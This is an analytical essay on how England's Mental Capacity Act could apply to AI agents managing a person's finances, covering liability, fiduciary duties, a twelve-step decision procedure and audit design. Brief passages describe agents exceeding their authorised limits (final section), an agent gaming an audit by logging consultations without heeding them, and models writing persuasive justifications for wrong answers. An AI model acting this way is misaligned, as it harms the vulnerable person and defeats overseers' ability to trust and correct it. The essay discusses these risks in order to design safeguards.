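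Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, probably won't help her. The Taskforce thinks that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will apply to AI mainly when it is part of a physical product. The Act might therefore cover a smart lock that injures her, but not an app that gives away her money. (The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, including for software.) If nobody was at fault, the Taskforce says, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on Mrs A. The two bodies are therefore closer than they first appear, because the Taskforce largely accepts that the gap the Commission describes is the ordinary result when nobody was careless. That result may be tolerable for a business, which can insure itself or complain at once, but it is much harsher on a customer whose illness stops her noticing the loss.

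### Fiduciary duties for AI systems

Attorneys and deputies owe fiduciary duties, or duties of loyalty, so they must not profit from their position or let their own interests conflict with the person's. Several scholars would extend such duties to AI and the companies behind it. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as "information fiduciaries". Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a procedure for designing and auditing a loyal system. The designer first identifies the system's context, whom it serves and what their interests are, and must then build it to pursue those interests loyally and carefully.

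Some of this would help Mrs A immediately. An agent built to be loyal would not accept commission from a charity or steer her towards the shop that pays its maker. But a loyal agent can still be mistaken about her interests, and the procedure doesn't include the steps section 4 requires, such as talking to her and consulting her attorney.

The main objection to making the software itself the fiduciary is that a court could not make it hand over profits or pay compensation, because it has no profits or money of its own. A court can order a disloyal attorney to do either, and can also remove the attorney. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Law Commission's related point that if AI systems became legal persons, there would need to be some way to punish one that committed a crime.

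Removal is the easier part, since switching off an AI agent is quicker than dismissing a daughter who is acting as attorney. But the company could install an identical copy the next day, so the court's order would have to bind the company. The law already accepts trust corporations as attorneys, so an attorney doesn't have to be human, and Parliament could require an AI system with legal personality to hold funds or insurance to pay claims. The danger is that a company could use a legally separate AI system to shield itself from its customers' claims. If that system had only £100 in its account, Mrs A could recover no more than £100 even if she won her case.

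It makes more sense to put the duty on the company, as Balkin proposed. But Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe duties that push them to favour its shareholders, so his proposal isn't a complete answer. A trust corporation acting as Mrs A's property attorney would have a similar conflict if it earned more by automating her decisions. It would also have to satisfy section 4(9), and it is hard to see whose reasonable belief it could rely on if none of its staff had ever looked at her case.

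The rules on deputies suggest a way to back the duty with money. Under section 19, the court can require a deputy to give the Public Guardian security, usually a bond that pays out if the deputy causes a loss. If companies that run agents for people losing capacity had to provide a similar bond, Mrs A's daughter could recover the £4,560 for her mother without first finding out which company's software had misread the message.

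## The whole procedure run by an AI agent

A bond pays Mrs A back after her agent has misread a message. Following the Act's steps in a fixed order could prevent some such mistakes, and software is good at not skipping steps. The Act doesn't present its steps as a single routine, and Parliament wrote them for people, so the order below and its application to an agent are inferences.

### Twelve steps

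1. Check authority: who may lawfully make this decision if she can't?
2. Name the decision.
3. Presume that she has capacity. If there is no reason for doubt, carry out the instruction and stop.
4. Help her decide.
5. Have a person test whether she can. If she can, carry out the instruction and stop.
6. Ask whether the decision can wait. If she may be able to make it before the deadline, go back to step 4.
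7. Gather her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.
8. Consult the people around her.
9. Compare the options against a purpose that a person has written down.
10. Decide, or hand over to someone with authority to decide.
11. Record what happened and why.
12. Review the decision on a set date, or sooner if something changes.

Most requests should end at step 3, and an order for milk nearly always will. The agent checks first who has authority to decide, even though nobody needs that authority until step 10. If it discovers only then that nobody has authority, it will already have questioned Mrs A, searched her letters and told her daughter about the gift, perhaps for nothing. The agent also has to start recording early, because if it waited until step 11 it would have to reconstruct Mrs A's answers.

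A longer procedure gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all twelve without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Some mistakes are harmless, and the agent may catch others at later steps, but if it names the wrong decision at step 2, every later step will be about the wrong decision.

### The gift under the three arrangements

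Suppose Mrs A's bills are £1,050 a month, she has no savings, and her boiler is old. She has an attorney for her money, who isn't her daughter. The table shows what the charity should get each month.

| What the conversation shows | Clerical tool | Adviser | Software decides and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can weigh the cost and still wants to give | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| Her illness prevents her from weighing it | £100, chosen by the attorney | £60 to £100, chosen by the attorney | £20 until the attorney decides |
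| The same, but she has no attorney | £20 while someone applies to the court | £20 while someone applies to the court | £20 while someone applies to the court |

In the first row, the arrangements lead to the same result because the decision is hers. She says she knows the gift will leave her £50 and would rather go short than let the animals down. Nobody consults the daughter or looks for a milder option.

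In the second row, the clerical tool assembles the file and the attorney does the rest. The attorney talks to Mrs A, her daughter and her friend, decides that Mrs A needs £600 for the boiler within two months, and settles on £100. The tool can still affect the result. If its search misses the email where Mrs A refused an appeal because of the boiler, the attorney may not realise that she would have put the boiler first, and may try the £400 for three months instead.

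The adviser adds an estimate that she would have given £60. Seeing that number may pull the attorney's own figure towards it, and a drop from £100 to £80 would mean £240 a year less for the charity. The attorney can guard against this by writing down a provisional figure before opening the estimate.

The software that decides and acts has no authority to choose a sum for her, so it must hand the decision over. If it paid £100 anyway, the charity would receive what the attorney would have sent, but nobody entitled to choose that sum would have chosen it. The software also decides for itself which row of the table applies. If it wrongly concludes that she can weigh the cost, it pays £400 from her account every month without any person having read the conversation.

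### What an outsider can check

An auditor could check parts of this routine using bank statements and phone logs, without knowing Mrs A or having a view about the gift. Other parts need someone to judge what the evidence means.

| Step | An outsider can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | whether the Public Guardian has registered the power | whether it covers this decision |
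| Help | when she saw the figures, and in what form | whether this was the help she needed |
| Test | her exact words | whether they show that she weighed the cost |
| Waiting | the number of postponements and the payment date | whether she is likely to be clearer tomorrow |
| Wishes | which messages the search found | whether she was joking |
| Consultation | whether someone asked the daughter before the decision | how much weight her answer deserves |
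| Options | whether the list included those the agent can't carry out | what the decision is for |
| Review | whether it took place on the date set | whether enough has changed to alter the sum |

The middle column is very useful. Nobody rang Carl Winspear's mother at three in the morning, and nobody rang RW's attorney for two weeks. Anyone reading a log would have seen both failures without having to judge the treatment. An agent could refuse to mark a decision as finished while an entry is missing.

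Rewarding an agent for the middle column alone would be dangerous, though. It could ring the daughter, log a four-minute call and recommend the same sum whatever she said, and each file would still pass the audit. A person therefore needs to read some complete files and check whether the answers affected the recommendation.

### How well people follow the Act

People often fail at both kinds of task, so an agent does not have to do them perfectly to be useful. A House of Lords committee reported on the Act in March 2014, and its chairman, Lord Hardie, said "the Act is good and it needs to be implemented" (UK Parliament, *The Mental Capacity Act is failing, says Lords*, 2014). Bartlett, the committee's specialist adviser, summed up the report in the title of an article, *Good Act, Poor Implementation* (2014).

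The social work magazine Community Care reports that the inquiry lasted ten months and drew on written evidence from 206 organisations and 15 sessions of oral evidence. The committee found that support for people to make their own decisions was "rare in practice". When a team was responsible for someone's care, the decision-maker could be unclear. Some staff treated their protection from liability as a general power to decide. The disability rights organisation MDAC quotes the committee's finding that the least restrictive option "is not routinely or adequately considered".

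The committee received evidence that cautious staff assumed people lacked capacity because of their impairments, while others used the presumption of capacity to avoid assessing or supporting people. Some people came to harm or died after they withdrew from services and social workers did not look closely enough at that decision. An AI agent could do the same kind of harm if it paid every request and cited the Act's presumption of capacity as its justification.

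The witnesses were not a random sample, and their evidence is twelve years old, but more recent evidence supports it. The *Annual Report 2023-2025* (2026) of the National Mental Capacity Forum, which promotes the Act, examines 17 reports that coroners issued between January 2023 and April 2024 to prevent future deaths. All of them mention the dead person's mental capacity. Capacity assessments were inadequate or absent, and in several cases professionals had paid little attention to what relatives knew.

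One of the 17 people was Mohammed Akramuzzaman, whom police officers found unwell at a railway station. They left after he nodded that he was all right and shook his head when they offered treatment. They never heard him speak or checked whether he could stand, and he died of hypothermia and an alcohol-related condition. If a person taps "OK", an agent has about as little evidence of their capacity as the officers had from that nod.

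Another was Regina Ademiluyi, who was 82 and had vascular dementia. The council had arranged her care until her daughter took over the money for it, and after that Ademiluyi received no care. She died malnourished and with severe pressure sores. Nobody had tried to assess her capacity, so it was unclear on what legal basis her daughter had gained control, a failure that Step 1 is meant to catch.

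These deaths can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because coroners chose them where something had gone wrong, in a country with more than 580,000 deaths a year. The Forum also describes good practice, such as how staff prepared to assess a man it calls Samuel James, whose stroke had damaged his language and sight. They took him to see his flat, photographed it, and used large pictures and simple words in a quiet room. He showed that he could decide to go home, although one colleague had said he "could not possibly" do so.

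The numbers are firmer for the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the procedure for authorising confinement in a hospital or care home. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025*, councils received 364,900 applications that year and completed 353,935, so the backlog grew by about 11,000. They closed 50.3% of the completed applications without any assessment, which left many people without an independent check. Not every such closure is a breach of the law, because some of those people may have died or moved before anyone could see them.

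Inspectors found similar problems. The Care Quality Commission's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* describes lengthy delays and wide variation between councils. The Care Home Environment's *SCIE urges action on Mental Capacity Act reform* reports that 67% of the councils inspected needed to improve how they ran the safeguards, according to an analysis by the Social Care Institute for Excellence. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The CQC and DoLS* quotes councils' view that care providers sometimes carried out poor capacity assessments before applying.

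All this predates the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, which changed who needs the safeguards, and little of it covers gifts. But much of it concerns missed deadlines, missing assessments and relatives nobody consulted. Software could help with those problems if somebody acted on its reminders.

Independent review may help with the harder judgements. The Care Quality Commission's *A way out* covers 88 people with autism or a learning disability whom hospitals had kept in long-term segregation. After reviews with an independent chair, 35 had left segregation by March 2026, although that number seems to include some still planning their discharge. There was no comparison group, so some might have left anyway. The equivalent for Mrs A, at step 12, would be a reviewer who works for neither the attorney nor the agent's maker.

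### A checklist without weights

After completing every step, an agent still has to work out a sum from the evidence. Engineers usually like to give a system something to maximise, but section 4 doesn't provide that because it sets no weights.

Suppose a developer scores two gifts from 0 to 1 on how well they follow Mrs A's wishes and how well they protect her from hardship. The £400 gift gets 1.0 and 0.2, and the £100 gift gets 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight given to her wishes, the totals are:

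£400: *w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.8*w*

£100: 0.4*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

They are equal when *w* is about 0.54. A weight of 0.50 gives £100, and a weight of 0.58 gives £400. Nothing in the Act or the case law would justify choosing one of these weights over the other, and the scores are just as arbitrary.

Judges have doubts even about balance sheets, a much milder method than a single score. 39 Essex Chambers quote the judge, Poole, in a 2024 case about a woman whose carers had covertly given her hormone treatment. He said that best interests involves "very different concepts", from medical risks to relationships, and thought that a balance sheet "may not be particularly helpful". If experienced judges can't always set out these concepts usefully in two columns, a single score is even less promising.

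The missing weights don't prove that a machine could never reach a sensible answer, because people have no weights either. Judges reason from the facts and from earlier cases, and a language model can produce reasoning of that kind without maximising any formula. But a human decision-maker has to hold a reasonable belief and can be made to defend it in court, which matters when two answers are both defensible.

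The formula could still be useful for checking whether the exact weight matters. If £100 came out ahead at every weight the attorney might reasonably use, the attorney wouldn't need to settle on one. If a small change in the weight reversed the result, as it does here, the software should report this and hand over the decision.

### A record that reads well

An attorney or auditor learns about the agent's reasoning mostly from its written explanation, but a language model can write a good one for almost any sum. In the Turkish study, models produced acceptable justifications for the wrong legal category. 39 Essex Chambers' objection to AI-written assessments raises the same problem for a court that has to rely on them.

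Records kept by people can leave out important facts. The National Mental Capacity Forum describes the inquest into the death of Christopher Smith, a prisoner who became fatally ill over about a week. Every witness from the healthcare trust accepted in person that there had been some failing in his care, but none had mentioned one in their written statements. In another of its cases, staff held a poorly documented best interests meeting about a woman it calls Mary Haslem and did not invite her attorney, who later sold her home. An agent's log would at least have recorded who was at the meeting.

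An auditor can test the agent's stated reasons by rerunning it on the file with one fact changed, just as they would test a claim that it used Mrs A's values. If the agent says it chose £100 because the daughter reported an old boiler, the auditor can change the file so that she reports a new one and check whether it still chooses £100. Nobody can test an attorney this way, because an attorney can't forget the first version and decide afresh.

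The auditor should repeat each version several times, since a model's answers can vary between runs. The choice of which fact to change also matters, because deleting the daughter's call might make no difference only because the bank statements already showed the same thing. Even a clear result shows only that the recommendation responds to the boiler, not that the boiler should have had that much influence, so a person still has to read the reasons and agree with them.

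### Thousands of small decisions

Mrs A's agent handles twenty requests a day, or 7,300 a year. Applying all twelve steps to each request would mean 87,600 steps a year, most of them about groceries, and the questions alone would make her life miserable.

Social care staff already deal with a smaller version of this. A carer who helps someone wash every morning doesn't hold a best interests meeting each time. Trix's *Making a Best Interests Decision*, from a practice manual for adult social care, explains that one decision can cover acts that staff then carry out routinely. The decision-makers must have agreed how to carry out those acts in the person's best interests, and the care plan must clearly record what they agreed. Staff carrying out each act must believe that the circumstances and the person's wishes haven't changed, that the decision is still in the person's best interests, and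 that this is still the least restrictive way to carry it out.

The manual is guidance about care and treatment, not a statute, and it can't give anyone authority over a bank account. But its structure suits an agent. The attorney could approve a rule such as "order the usual groceries, up to £60 a week", and the agent could apply it until something changes. Since the agent has no belief of its own to rely on, the rule must list the events that suspend it, such as a hospital admission, two refused deliveries or Mrs A saying she no longer wants the bread.

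Standing rules make a wrong decision easy to repeat. If the attorney wrote the grocery rule in March without knowing that Mrs A had stopped eating meat, the agent would order mince every week, and every order would comply with the rule. The attorney should therefore check a sample of individual actions as well as the totals. The attorney would need to inspect 299 randomly chosen actions to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that affects 1% of them (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). Over a year, that is about 25 a month, which is tedious but possible. Serious decisions still need individual checks, because a single bad one could empty her account.

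### When people want an agent to take over

The routine assumes that Mrs A and those around her accept the agent's part in it. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) explored this by interviewing American participants: 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. Participants looked at storyboards of imagined agents. In one, an agent told a woman that she had been giving her niece unusually large sums. In another, an agent locked the front door when a man with a history of wandering tried to leave.

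The healthy group mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did what they told it to do. People with memory problems wanted it to be more active and to speak up for them when they no longer could. Caregivers wanted control of the agent because they felt responsible for the older adult, and several wanted the final say. Chang and colleagues propose changing the agent's role over time, from a tool to a coach and then an advocate for the older adult, and from a tool to an adviser for the caregiver.

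The interviews support keeping the roles of advocate and decision-maker separate. A 70-year-old woman with memory problems wanted the "bot" written into her legal paperwork, but she imagined it supplying information so that her financial adviser, attorney and health professionals could make "the needed decisions". This is close to the adviser arrangement. In England, she could write down that she wants her attorney to hear what the agent has recorded about her wishes. She wouldn't need to name the agent as an attorney, which would put the whole power of attorney at risk.

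The study can't show when an agent should take on a larger role, because it recorded attitudes to agents that did not exist and participants sorted themselves into the groups. Seven of the 16 people in the healthy group reported memory problems on the questionnaire, and only one of the nine in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Caregivers also took part in the sessions with those nine, which may have made it harder for the nine to complain about their caregivers. Wording also affected attitudes in pilot sessions, where people with memory problems were more open to the same scenarios when the researchers said "bot" instead of "AI" or "agent".

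Participants wanted an agent that would know them well by the time they needed it, but many of the healthy ones did not want to start using one yet. Some worried that accepting help would make dementia more likely. If Mrs A had waited for her diagnosis before using an agent, it would have had no record of her from before the disease, and step 7 would have depended on old letters and her family.

Caregivers also feared a constant stream of alerts. Step 10 works only if the attorney reads the request to take over, and an attorney who gets forty requests a week may start approving them unread. For the gift, one message with the deadline, the figures and Mrs A's own words would be better than nine daily reminders.

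### Agents that go beyond their authority

Handing over also depends on the agent stopping. AI agents sometimes do more than their users or developers have authorised, so a developer can't assume a very capable model will keep to a limit just because its instructions contain one. These cases don't show how often an agent that pays pensioners' bills would exceed its instructions.

An instruction telling Mrs A's agent "do not choose a gift for her" is therefore not enough. The limit should be somewhere the agent can't change it. Her bank could refuse any new or larger monthly payment until a person confirms it through a separate channel, such as a phone call that the agent can't answer. While Mrs A has capacity, she should give that confirmation herself, because a safeguard that let only her attorney release the £400 would take the decision away from her.
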